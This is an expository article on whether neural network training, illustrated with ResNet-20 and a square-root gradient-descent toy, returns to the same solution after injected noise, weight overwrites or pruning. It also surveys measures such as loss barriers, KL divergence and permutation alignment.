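# Recovery of Neural Network Training from Injected Noise, Weight Perturbations and Pruning

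## Neural network training and the definition of an optimizing system

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. This takes thousands or millions of small steps, and many things can disturb it. A faulty chip may write a wrong number into memory, a repeated run may present the examples in a different order, or an engineer may delete part of a trained network to reduce the computation it needs and then train what is left. Networks often lose little accuracy after such perturbations, but it is less clear whether training ends where it would have without them.

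*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) proposes that this kind of recovery distinguishes optimization from other processes. An optimizing system keeps moving toward the same small set of outcomes even when something disturbs it. Flint's opening example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, and still finds it after someone overwrites its current estimate. Neural networks train by a version of the same method, but whether their training meets the definition depends on what counts as the same outcome, and for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights there are several reasonable choices.

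### How a network trains

The running example is ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 20 layers and about 274,000 weights. It sorts tiny colour photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained it with the settings below.

The weights are random at the start, and the network is right about one time in ten. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the correct labels. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1 under the usual formula, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

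Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. For every weight, the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights a little way in the downhill direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all 274,000 weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (the list of slopes, one per weight) and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training is slow if the learning rate is too low, but if it is too high, the weights overshoot and the loss can oscillate or grow without limit.

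Computing the loss on all 50,000 training images before each step would be slow, so the program uses a small random sample called a mini-batch. ResNet-20 trains on 128 images at a time, within the usual range of 10 to 1000 given in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. One pass through all the images then takes about 390 steps, and the full run of 63,000 steps makes about 160 passes. The program reshuffles the images before each pass and typically also alters them at random, for instance by flipping them left to right. This version of gradient descent is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the randomness from the order of the data and the random alterations is called SGD noise. Because of SGD noise, two runs that start from identical weights soon follow different paths.

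The learning rate changes during training according to a learning-rate schedule. For ResNet-20 it is 0.1 for the first 32,000 steps, 0.01 until step 48,000 and 0.001 after that. The schedule matters for recovery because a network perturbed at step 1,000 still has 31,000 steps at the full rate ahead of it, while one perturbed at step 50,000 has only 13,000 steps left. For the same gradient, each of those later steps moves the weights a hundredth as far as a step at the full rate.

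By the end of training, the network classifies 91.7% of new images correctly. During training, the program can save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at one moment. Checkpoints make experiments on recovery possible, because a researcher can load one twice, disturb one copy, train both and compare the results. Fine-tuning, which also starts from a checkpoint, is further training of an already trained network, usually on new data. For example, someone might take the finished ResNet-20 and train it on images of ten kinds of bird.

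*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) treats training as one operation applied repeatedly to the weights, with a random input at each step for the mini-batch, the changes to the images and small hardware irregularities. If those random inputs are fixed, the final network depends only on the starting weights. Training is then a dynamical system, a state that evolves by a fixed rule, which is the kind of object Flint's definition concerns.

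### Flint's definition

The definition begins with a configuration space, the set of all states that the system could be in. For a computer running gradient descent, Flint took this to be every physical arrangement of the machine. He rejected the narrower space of possible answers, which here would be the possible weights, because it leaves out whatever is doing the optimizing. For ResNet-20, the configuration therefore includes the weights, the training program, the images, the counter that tracks the current step, and the chips. This breadth is useful because some perturbations that matter in practice, such as a changed data order, do not directly alter the weights.

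The configuration space contains a target set, which is the states that the system tends to reach, and a basin of attraction, which is all the states from which it reaches them. An optimizing system moves from any state in the basin to the target set, and keeps moving towards the same target set if something perturbs it on the way. Flint added that the target set must be smaller than the basin. A capped bottle of water doesn't meet this condition, because the cap keeps the water molecules inside but the set of states they end in is the same as the set they started in.

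Trained networks meet the size condition by a very large margin. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the probability that randomly drawn starting weights for Pythia 31M, a very small language model, would land in the region around the trained weights where the model behaves nearly the same. The estimate is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, yet training routinely reaches such a region. Methods of this kind tend to underestimate this probability, but only a very large error would matter here.

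The literature uses "basin" in two senses. Many machine learning papers, including Kwok and colleagues', call a connected region of low loss a "loss basin". Flint's basin of attraction is the much larger set of states that flow towards the target, most of which have a high loss. Scherlis and Belrose drew the same distinction in a footnote. From here on, "basin of attraction" has Flint's meaning, and "region" means a connected area of low loss.

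If a perturbation pushes a system out of its basin of attraction, the system no longer heads for its old target, and Flint said that it "dies". This can happen in training when a perturbation sets a weight to a value too large for the hardware to represent. The loss and its gradient can then become undefined, and if this happens, every later step writes more undefined values into the network. A system that stays inside the basin should by definition recover, so one reviewer of *The ground of optimization* called the clause about perturbations redundant.

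### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint offered three measures for comparing optimizing systems, all of them informal.

A system's robustness depends on how many dimensions it can be perturbed along without changing where it tends to go, and how large a perturbation it tolerates along each. A ball rolling in a valley is robust to changes in its position and speed, but not to being reshaped into a cube, which would stop it rolling. For ResNet-20, the natural dimensions are the 274,000 weights, and there is no reason to expect the same tolerance along all of them or at every stage of the training run.

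Duality is the extent to which a system divides into an engine that does the optimizing and an object that is optimized. A robot moving a vase divides neatly in this way, unlike a tree. Flint expected systems that divide neatly to tolerate damage to the object much better than damage to the engine. Training looks like a clear case, with the weights as the object and the training program, data and hardware as the engine. If one weight is overwritten, later steps can correct it, but if the minus sign in the update rule is changed to a plus, every later step makes the network worse.

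A system is retargetable if a tiny change can turn it into an equally good optimizing system with a different target. A ball in a valley is not retargetable, but the robot is, because altering a few memory cells will make it move the vase to another spot. Training is highly retargetable. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" in the data files makes the same program produce, just as reliably, a network that calls cats dogs. A perturbation to training can therefore do two kinds of harm. It can push the weights away from an unchanged target, or it can change the target, in which case training runs smoothly but reaches the wrong one.

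### A ball, a tree and a billiard table

Three of Flint's examples can stand for the possible answers about training.

A ball rolling through a valley with several low points will still come to rest at a low point if it is pushed, although perhaps a different one. Flint counted this as an optimizing system whose target set has several members. If training is like the ball, a perturbed run still ends at a good network, and if the perturbation is small enough, it may be the same network the run was heading for.

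A tree that loses a branch keeps growing until it reaches full size. Flint put the tree in the same class as the ball, because a tree has many full-grown shapes and the cut only changes which one it reaches. But the tree's final shape still shows where the branch came off, whereas the ball shows no sign of the push once it has settled. A network that permanently loses some of its weights and then trains back to its old accuracy would resemble the tree.

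Flint uses billiard balls as an example of a system that does not optimize. Moving one ball a few inches while the others are in motion makes the whole set come to rest in a different arrangement. The system has no tendency to move back toward the arrangement it was heading for, and Flint found no dimension along which it is robust.

That verdict is open to question because it depends on the choice of target set, not on the physics of the table. If the target set is every state in which all the balls are still, the table reaches it from nearly any starting state, even if someone disturbs the balls on the way. These states are also a tiny fraction of the table's possible states, so the table meets the definition as written. It fails only if the target is a particular arrangement of the balls, which is evidently what Flint had in mind.

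### What counts as the same outcome

Training has the same ambiguity, and at least three target sets are worth separating.

The loosest target is any low-loss network. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines the goal of training this way, as finding any weights that at least approximately minimize the loss. ResNet-20 reaches this target consistently. When Frankle and colleagues trained it from three random starting points, its accuracy varied by about a tenth of a percentage point.

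A stricter target is the set of networks that give the same output as the undisturbed network on every image. Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal outputs. A ResNet-20 with 91.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set misclassifies 830 of the 10,000 images. Two such networks could misclassify entirely different images, and would then disagree on 1,660 images.

The third target is the connected low-loss region of weights where the undisturbed run ended. Frankle and colleagues tested for it by training two copies of ResNet-20 from the same starting weights with different SGD noise, then blending the two sets of final weights in various proportions. Both copies were good classifiers, but some of the blends were no better than guessing. Changing only the SGD noise at the very start therefore sent training to a different low-loss region. Under this change, training behaves as an optimizing system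 if the target is any low-loss network, but not if the target is the original region.

Networks in different regions of weight space can compute the same function. Renumbering the neurons in a layer, and moving their connections with them, rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes. A layer of 64 neurons allows about 10⁸⁹ such renumberings, so one function has copies scattered throughout weight space. Two networks in the same region can also compute different functions, because they have similar loss but may make different mistakes.

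A stricter definition of recovery would require training to return to the exact weights of the undisturbed run. Most networks can't meet this requirement, for a reason that has little to do with how well training works. Scherlis and Belrose noticed that several pixel positions in a collection of handwritten digits are never used. The network multiplies the weight on an always-blank pixel by zero, so the weight doesn't affect the loss and its gradient is zero. Gradient descent therefore never reverses a change to that weight, unless the program also shrinks all weights slightly at each step, as many do. Flint gives a similar example of a satellite that is pushed into a new orbit and neither returns to the old one nor flies off wildly. A change to an unused weight is harmless, so a definition of recovery that counted it as a failure would not be very useful.

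Recovery is easier to find when the target is looser, but it is also less interesting. Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, made this precise for a simple grid world. In their terms, a system looks more like an optimizing system the wider the range of circumstances it can cope with and the more restrictive the target it still reaches. They also reversed the definition by fixing the circumstances first, then looking for the smallest target that the system reaches in all of them. The reversed form is the useful one for training, where the question is whether a network perturbed in a given way at a given point in the run still arrives at the same region of weights, only at the same function, or only at a low loss, and how large the perturbation has to be before the network fails to reach even a low loss.

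## Gradient descent on a simple function after its value is overwritten

Flint's square-root program adjusts a single number, so it takes only a little arithmetic to see what any perturbation does to it. The number x is the current estimate of √2. The loss is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2, and its slope is 4x(x² − 2). With a step size of 0.01, each step of gradient descent is

x ← x − 0.01 · 4x(x² − 2) = x(1 − 0.04(x² − 2))

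Starting from 1.0, the estimate moves to 1.04, then 1.078, then 1.114, and reaches 1.297 after ten steps. The first step removes about 10% of the remaining distance to √2, and later steps remove close to 16% each. The program stops when the slope falls below 0.00000001, which takes 121 steps. (The code in *The ground of optimization* has a step size of 0.001, which gives nearly the same path about ten times more slowly.)

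Suppose someone overwrites the estimate after the tenth step. The program keeps no record of earlier estimates, so it continues exactly as if it had started from the new value.

| New value | Next three estimates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.84, 1.738, 1.667 | returns to √2 |
| −1 | −1.04, −1.078, −1.114 | goes to −√2 |
| 0 | none | stops and reports 0 |
| 6 | −2.16, −1.930, −1.797 | goes to −√2 |
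| 7 | −6.16, 2.697, 2.128 | returns to √2 |
| 8 | −11.84, 53.6, −6,103 | diverges |

When the new value is 2, the program recovers as Flint described and stops after about 125 steps in total instead of 121.

Flint slightly overstated the recovery in adding that, given time to converge fully, the final answer would be bit-for-bit identical to the undisturbed one. The undisturbed run approaches √2 from below and the perturbed run approaches it from above, so the stopping rule leaves their answers about a billionth apart. Removing the rule would narrow the gap but not always close it, because very close to √2 the correction becomes too small to change the stored number. A recovery test therefore has to accept any answer within a small interval around √2.

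### Two solutions and an outer edge

From the new value −1, gradient descent converges to −√2 instead of √2. This can happen because the loss is the same at x and −x, so both roots have zero loss. As with ResNet-20, whether the program has recovered depends on the target set. It has recovered if the target is zero loss, but not if the target is the positive root.

The function has a hump between its two roots, with its top at zero, where the slope is exactly zero. If the value is overwritten with 0, the program stops because the slope is zero, and reports 0 as the square root of two. A value slightly off the top, such as 0.01, does reach a root, because each step at first enlarges it by about 8%.

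Gradient descent overshoots from large values because the slope grows roughly with the cube of x. At 6 the slope is 816, so one step moves the estimate by 8.16, past both roots to −2.16. From 7 the estimate overshoots twice and happens to return to the positive side. From 8 it lands at −11.84, farther from zero than it started, so the next jump is larger. By the sixth step the estimate is about 10⁸⁴, and the program crashes because the loss is too large for Python to represent.

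The boundary between recovery and divergence is where a step turns x into −x. This happens when 0.04(x² − 2) = 2, so x² = 52 and x is about ±7.21. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) solves a rescaled version of the same problem exactly. For step sizes that are not too large, nearly every nonzero starting value inside the boundary leads to one of the two roots. The exceptions are isolated starting values from which descent lands exactly on zero, such as √27.

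Hofmann also pointed out that the sign of the starting value doesn't determine which root the run reaches. The first step changes the sign of the estimate when x² is above 27, or x above about 5.20. Starting values from there to 6.79 lead to −√2, those between 6.79 and 7.13 lead to √2, and those between 7.13 and about 7.195 lead to −√2. The bands keep alternating and narrowing up to the boundary. Near x = 2, a perturbation of 0.01 doesn't change the endpoint, but near x = 7.2 it can change which root the program finds, or whether it finds one.

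With two or more variables, this sensitivity can be much worse. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) studies gradient descent on two lists of numbers, u and v, whose product should equal a given target. If u and v are the same single number and the target is 2, the paper's formula for the largest usable step size gives the same boundary, x² = 52. But in general this problem has a continuous family of solutions instead of two. Liang and Montúfar proved that any neighbourhood of a boundary point, however small, contains starting points that lead to solutions of every possible size, and others that lead to zero, which is not a solution. Near the boundary, measuring the starting point more precisely therefore does not help predict the endpoint. They also observed that training deep networks on real data was chaotic with large step sizes but stable with smaller ones.

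The boundary also depends on the step size η. In Flint's example it lies at x² = 2 + 1/(2η), so the program can recover from larger perturbations when the steps are smaller. At the paper's step size of 0.001, the boundary is about 22.4, and overwriting the estimate with 23 makes the program diverge, although *The ground of optimization* says that the initial estimate "can be any number whatsoever". Flint's definition allows for such a limit, and the interval from −22.4 to 22.4 is far larger than a target of one or two points.

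A perturbation can also change the step size, which is part of what Flint would call the engine. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (Chen and Bruna, 2022) showed that, for a family of functions that includes this one up to scale, gradient descent with a step size slightly above the threshold for convergence settles into an oscillation between two values. For Flint's function, the threshold is 0.125. If someone raises the step size from 0.01 to 0.13 during the run, the estimate ends up alternating between about 1.255 and 1.532. Later steps don't correct this because they all use the new step size, but the estimate converges again if someone restores the old one.

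### How many extra steps a perturbation costs

When a perturbation stays well inside one basin, the remaining question is how long recovery takes. In *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*, Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018) found an upper limit on this time for any training method that approaches a single solution at a steady rate. They call such methods "self-correcting" because they tend to remove errors. The limit applies whatever causes the perturbation, including hardware failures and rounding.

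They write a perturbed run as

yₖ₊₁ = f(yₖ + δₖ)

where yₖ is the list of weights after k steps, f is one step of training, and δₖ is the perturbation added to the weights just before the next step. If nothing goes wrong at that point, δₖ is zero. The run starts from weights x₀ and heads for a solution x\*, and ‖·‖ denotes the length of a list of numbers, so ‖x₀ − x\*‖ is the starting distance from the solution. The main assumption is that each step multiplies the distance to x\* by at most c, a number between 0 and 1, and does so from the perturbed weights too.

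The iteration cost is the number of extra steps that the perturbed run needs to come within some chosen distance of x\*. If the perturbations eventually stop, then

iteration cost ≤ log(1 + Δ/‖x₀ − x\*‖) / log(1/c), where Δ = Σ c⁻ᵏ‖δₖ‖

The sum runs over all the perturbations. If they are random, their average sizes go into the formula.

The proof follows the distance to the solution through one step. A perturbation can increase that distance by at most its own length, and the training step then multiplies the total by c or less:

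‖yₖ₊₁ − x\*‖ ≤ c(‖yₖ − x\*‖ + ‖δₖ‖)

Applying this inequality at every step shows that, after the last perturbation, the distance at step k is at most cᵏ(‖x₀ − x\*‖ + Δ), the same limit as for an undisturbed run that started Δ farther away. Multiplying a perturbation at step k by c⁻ᵏ gives the equivalent extra distance at the start. This factor grows with k because later perturbations have fewer steps in which to shrink. The bound is the number of steps needed to make up the extra starting distance.

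Suppose c = 0.9 and the starting distance is 1. A nudge of length 0.1 at step 20 is equivalent to adding 0.1/0.9²⁰, or about 0.82, to the starting distance. It delays the run by at most log(1.82)/log(1/0.9), or about 6 steps. At step 50, the same nudge is equivalent to adding 19.4 and delays the run by at most about 29 steps. By then the undisturbed run is only 0.005 from the solution, so the nudge can move it back to a distance of about 0.105, which it first reached around step 21.

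In this setting, a late nudge delays convergence more than an early one but never changes the point that training converges to. It can still affect the result if training stops after a fixed number of steps. If the run above stops at step 60, the late nudge can leave it 0.037 from the solution instead of 0.002. In a neural network, which has many possible endpoints, the timing of the nudge can also affect which one training reaches.

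The bound describes the worst case, a perturbation directly away from the solution. Qiao and colleagues tested it on multinomial logistic regression, a simple classifier with one layer of weights. They perturbed the weights once, at step 50 of a run that normally took about 100 steps. Random perturbations usually added far fewer steps than the bound allowed, while perturbations aimed away from the solution came close to it. Resetting a random subset of the weights to their initial values added nearly as many steps as the aimed perturbations. This is plausible, since a reset undoes the progress those weights have made.

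### When the bound does not apply

The assumption about c holds for gradient descent with a suitable step size on a strongly convex loss, which is a single bowl that curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. Flint's function is strongly convex near √2, where c is about 0.84, but not everywhere. Starting from −1, the first step goes to −1.04, which is farther from √2, so the assumption fails. Qiao and colleagues acknowledged that if a loss has several basins, a perturbation can push the run into another one, and it then converges to a different solution. Their bound still holds if the perturbations are too small to do this, but they left the question of how small to later work.

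Their bound also requires the perturbations to stop. If a perturbation of size s can occur at every step, the run may never get closer to the solution than sc/(1 − c), because at that distance each perturbation adds as much error as the next step removes. With c = 0.9, this distance is 9s. This happens in practice when weights are stored at low precision, because rounding perturbs them at every step. The rounding errors have to be small because training cannot remove their combined effect.

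Stochastic gradient descent, which trains ResNet-20, also breaks the assumption, because its random mini-batches keep moving the weights even near a solution, so no fixed c applies. Qiao and colleagues sketched an extension for strongly convex losses in which the step size shrinks over time. The effect of old perturbations still fades, but more slowly. With a common choice of step sizes, it falls in proportion to 1/k, so halving it after k steps takes another k steps.

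### Restoring only the weights that were lost

Qiao and colleagues used the bound to design SCAR (Self-Correcting Algorithm Recovery), a system for training models whose weights are spread over several machines. When one machine fails, its share of the weights is lost. The traditional remedy is to reload the latest checkpoint on every machine, which also discards the recent progress of the weights that survived. SCAR reloads only the lost weights. The resulting mixture of old and new weights may never have occurred during training, but it is closer to the state just before the failure than the full checkpoint is. If the failure removes a random quarter of the weights, the perturbation is typically half as large as with a full reload.

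SCAR can also replace full checkpoints with partial ones, saving an eighth of the weights eight times as often and choosing those that have changed most since their last save. This writes the same amount of data but keeps the saved values closer to the current ones. Choosing the eighth at random nearly always made recovery slower than saving full checkpoints.

Reloading only the lost weights reduced the number of extra iterations needed to converge by 59 to 89% when a quarter of the weights were lost, but by only 12 to 42% when three quarters were. When SCAR also used the selective checkpoints, it reduced the extra iterations after losing half the weights by 78 to 95% compared with the traditional method.

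These tests used four models: multinomial logistic regression, matrix factorization for predicting users' ratings of films and jokes, a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation, and a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits. The topic model was trained by repeatedly reassigning words to topics at random, not by gradient descent. Its inclusion suggests that self-correction is common to many methods that improve an answer step by step. The convolutional network, the only neural network among them, had two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and is the closest of the four to ResNet-20. Its runs counted as finished when the loss reached 0.08, which does not show whether the network had returned to its old solution or found another equally good one.

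## How to tell whether a perturbed run returned to the same solution

Each of the three target sets for training corresponds to a kind of recovery. A perturbed run recovers in loss if it reaches the loss or accuracy of the undisturbed run. It recovers in function if it gives the same outputs as the undisturbed run on every example. It recovers in region if the two runs end linearly mode connected, meaning the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights.

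The measures below are ordered from loosest to strictest, but only roughly, because two networks can pass a strict test and fail a looser one.

### Loss and accuracy

A gap in final loss or accuracy shows damage that training has not undone, but one measure can show a gap when the other does not. Suppose a classifier gives an image of a cat a score of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Converting the scores to probabilities in the usual way gives a loss of 0.13. If a perturbation halves all the scores, "cat" still wins but the loss rises to 0.31. The run has then recovered its accuracy but not its loss, although doubling all the scores would restore the loss.

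### Outputs on individual examples

The most direct measure of function is the share of examples that two networks label differently:

D = number of examples with different labels / number of examples

The number of test images on which two networks disagree has to be read alongside their accuracy, because more accurate networks have fewer images on which they could disagree. Frankle and colleagues accounted for this when they compared pairs of pruned ResNet-20s. In one setting, the pairs disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images, half of the possible 2,200. In another, where the networks were more accurate, they disagreed on about 350 of a possible 1,700, or 21%. Disagreement therefore fell by more than the higher accuracy alone would explain.

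Comparing the two networks' predictions on new images is a better test than comparing them on training images. By the end of training, both networks usually label nearly all the training images correctly, so they would agree on those even if they had found different solutions.

Counting labels ignores confidence. If one network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, both answer "cat" and D is zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks up the difference:

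KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

Here p and q are the probabilities from the two networks, and the sum runs over all possible answers s. In the example it is about 0.33 bits. It is zero only when the two networks give identical probabilities.

KL divergence suits language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used it to compare Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order. Between about steps 16 and 256, the models grew more alike as they all learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they grew apart even though every model's loss kept falling, so a falling loss does not show that models are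 becoming more alike in function. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

Averaging over tokens can hide where models differ. The models agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but on infrequent tokens they ended up further apart than before training. A perturbed language model could therefore seem to have recovered on ordinary text but still differ from the unperturbed one on rare names.

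Fehlauer and colleagues did not use correlation, a common alternative, because it can misrepresent how similar two models' outputs are. Two untrained models give every token nearly the same probability, so their outputs are almost identical, but their correlation is close to zero because the small deviations are random and unrelated. Two models that rank tokens by frequency, one much more confidently than the other, have a correlation close to one despite their different outputs.

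To judge whether a KL divergence is large or small, we need a scale. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated one from the probabilities that models assign to 10,000 texts. Pythia models with 410 million weights, trained from different seeds, ended about 0.1 bits per byte of text apart. Late in training, a single model moved by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte in 1,000 steps. Models of different sizes were 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte apart. A perturbed 410-million-weight model that ends 0.1 bits per byte from the unperturbed run therefore differs from it about as much as a model trained from a new seed would.

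### Internal representations

Two networks may give the same answers for different reasons, so researchers also compare what happens inside them. Kwok and colleagues used Angular CKA (centered kernel alignment) on the output of the last block of layers. The calculation begins by showing both networks the same 1,000 images. For each network, it makes a table of how similarly the network responds internally to every pair of images. One network might respond to two cats in nearly the same way and to a ship quite differently. After centring the tables, which removes the average response, the calculation treats each table as one long list of numbers and finds the angle between them:

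d = arccos(⟨K, M⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖M‖))

K and M are the two tables, and ⟨K, M⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. An angle of 0 means the networks group the images in the same way, and the maximum angle, π/2, means their groupings have nothing in common.

Reordering the neurons doesn't change the result, because each table entry sums contributions from all of them. But two networks separated by a small angle can still produce different outputs. For example, swapping the "cat" and "dog" outputs in the final layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged but swaps the network's cat and dog predictions. A large angle can also be harmless if the networks differ mainly in activity that doesn't affect the final layer's output.

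### The loss barrier and a network with two neurons

Recovery in region depends on the weights between two networks as well as on the networks themselves. If θ and θ′ are their weights, Kwok and colleagues define the loss barrier as

B = max over α from 0 to 1 of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)]

The first term is the loss of a blended network. The other two terms together give the loss that network would have if loss changed evenly from one end of the line to the other. Researchers test a limited number of blends, 11 in this case.

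Frankle and colleagues used the error rate instead of the loss and tested 30 blends. They subtracted the plain average of the two networks' error rates from the highest error rate on the line, and counted a barrier below 2% as zero. The two definitions agree when both networks are equally good, but a perturbed run may end slightly worse. If the loss rises steadily from 0.1 at one end to 0.5 at the other, the formula above gives a barrier of zero, while subtracting the plain average gives 0.2. The formula above is therefore safer for a run that has only partly recovered.

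A very small network shows how a barrier can mislead. It has one input x and two hidden neurons, and it computes the absolute value |x| as

relu(x) + relu(−x)

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If two relu neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1, swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1. The sum of their weighted outputs stays the same, so the network's output is identical for every input x.

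The distance between the two sets of weights is nevertheless √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. Halfway between them, both incoming weights are zero, and so is the output. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the loss is the average squared error, the loss is zero at both ends and 1/3 at the midpoint, so there is a barrier of 1/3 between two networks that compute the same function. Putting the second network's neurons back in their old order removes the barrier.

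### Reordering the neurons

The same freedom exists in every layer of an ordinary network. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write it for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂η(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and η is a function such as relu that acts on each neuron separately. If P is a table that reorders the neurons and Pᵀ is its reverse, then

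W₂Pᵀη(PW₁x) = W₂η(W₁x)

Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in different orders, which is called permutation symmetry. A loss barrier between two runs may therefore come only from the order of their neurons. To check, a researcher reorders one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the barrier again.

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes three methods for finding the best neuron order. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same data. Weight matching pairs neurons with similar weights, but solving this exactly for all layers together is computationally intractable, so the standard algorithm improves one layer at a time. The third method searches directly for an order that gives the midpoint network a low loss. It performs best but needs an additional round of training.

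None of these methods is sure to find the best order, so a remaining barrier of, say, 0.4 shows only that the lowest possible barrier after reordering is 0.4 or less. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) showed how much the choice of method can matter in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They trained pairs of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from different starting weights and aligned each pair in several ways.

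| Alignment method | Barrier, image classifiers (CIFAR-10) | Barrier, small GPT-2 language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching without rotations | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotations | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The rotations are possible because all the layers of a transformer read from and write to a shared vector. Rotating this vector and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the network's function unchanged. For the image classifiers, a better alignment completely removed the barrier that remained after activation matching. With activation matching alone, they would have appeared to lie in separate regions.

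Other architectures have symmetries of their own. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) derives the symmetries of models in which a gate distributes each input among several smaller networks, called experts. The model's output stays the same if the experts are reordered along with their gate scores, or if the same amount is added to all the scores.

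Even the two-neuron network has a symmetry that reordering can't undo. Multiplying both incoming weights by 10 and dividing both outgoing weights by 10 gives a network that still computes |x|. The straight line from the original to this version has a barrier of about 1.4, and no order of the neurons removes it. Bürgin and colleagues add that some changes to a network leave its outputs nearly the same on real data but not on every possible input. For example, if a neuron loses its input from one pixel, the neighbouring pixels may still provide enough information to estimate that pixel's brightness. So a barrier that remains after reordering doesn't prove that two networks behave differently on real images.

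Better alignment also makes the test less informative for a perturbed run. The transformers that Theus and colleagues aligned had different starting weights, so neither was a disturbed copy of the other. If independent runs can pass the test, a pass does not show that a perturbed run has returned to its own former region. Recovery in region therefore means a low barrier with the neurons left in their original order. If a run fails this test, reordering its neurons can show whether it arrived at a rearranged copy of the old solution.

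### What a zero barrier leaves open

Two networks with no barrier between them can still behave differently. When Frankle and colleagues compared pairs of unpruned networks, they saw no relation between the barrier and the number of images that the two networks classified differently. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with zero barrier still had a non-zero Angular CKA.

In very wide networks, the barrier can disappear even between solutions from independent training runs. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) averaged the weights of such pairs without reordering any neurons. With layers 16 times the usual width, the average of two VGG-11 image classifiers was only 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the originals. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, accuracy fell by 2.7 points, slightly above the 2% threshold. The barrier in loss also came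 close to zero once the output scores were rescaled.

These averages work because each network's weights produce little output when applied to the other's activations, so the averaged network can carry out both computations with little interference. Its output is close to the combined output of the two originals, up to a scale factor. In this case, a low barrier shows only that the two solutions can coexist in one network, and they may still be different solutions.

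Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, went further and looked for an order of neurons that minimizes the interference. After reordering, they could combine a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing by adding their weights. Networks can therefore be merged successfully after reordering even if they learned different tasks.

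At its standard width, ResNet-20 shows large barriers between runs that separate at the start of training, so a zero barrier is evidence that a perturbed run returned to the same solution. For any other network, a researcher should first check that unrelated runs of the same design have a barrier between them.

### Curved paths

If the straight line between two networks crosses a barrier, a curve may go around it. Crisostomi recounts that two groups found such curves independently in 2018. One group joined just two straight segments at a bend and used training to place them where the loss was low. Mode connectivity means that a low-loss path of any shape exists, and linear mode connectivity is the special case in which the path is straight.

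The two-neuron network helps to explain why curves are so common. On any path that swaps its neurons, straight or curved, each neuron's incoming weight must change sign and therefore pass through zero. When a neuron's incoming weight is zero, that neuron outputs zero, and the network outputs zero for at least half of the inputs, so the loss is at least 1/6.

Adding a third neuron with all its weights at zero lets the first two swap weights while the loss stays at zero. The third neuron's incoming weight can be set to 1 without changing the output, because its outgoing weight is zero. The first and third neurons then both compute relu(x), so the output stays the same if the first's outgoing weight falls from 1 to 0 while the third's rises by the same amount. The first neuron's incoming weight can then move from 1 to −1 without any effect, and the first neuron can replace the second in the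 same way. The second can then replace the third, which completes the swap.

According to Tran and colleagues, earlier experiments showed that a curve of low error can link nearly any two solutions. Finding such a curve between two networks therefore adds little to knowing that both are good, which is partly why Kwok and colleagues left curved paths out of their study. A straight path of low error is a more selective test. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, a 2026 paper, notes that linear connectivity typically fails between independently trained networks unless their symmetries are accounted for first.

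### Distance between weights

The strictest measure is the length of the difference between two sets of weights:

‖θ − θ′‖ = √(Σ(θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)²)

If the distance between two networks' weights is zero, the networks are identical and every other measure agrees, but any other distance is hard to interpret. The networks with swapped neurons are 2.8 apart and compute the same function, while a much smaller change to a few important weights can ruin a network. Frankle and colleagues found that copies of ResNet-20 could end with no barrier between them and still be separated by more than half the distance the network travels during training.

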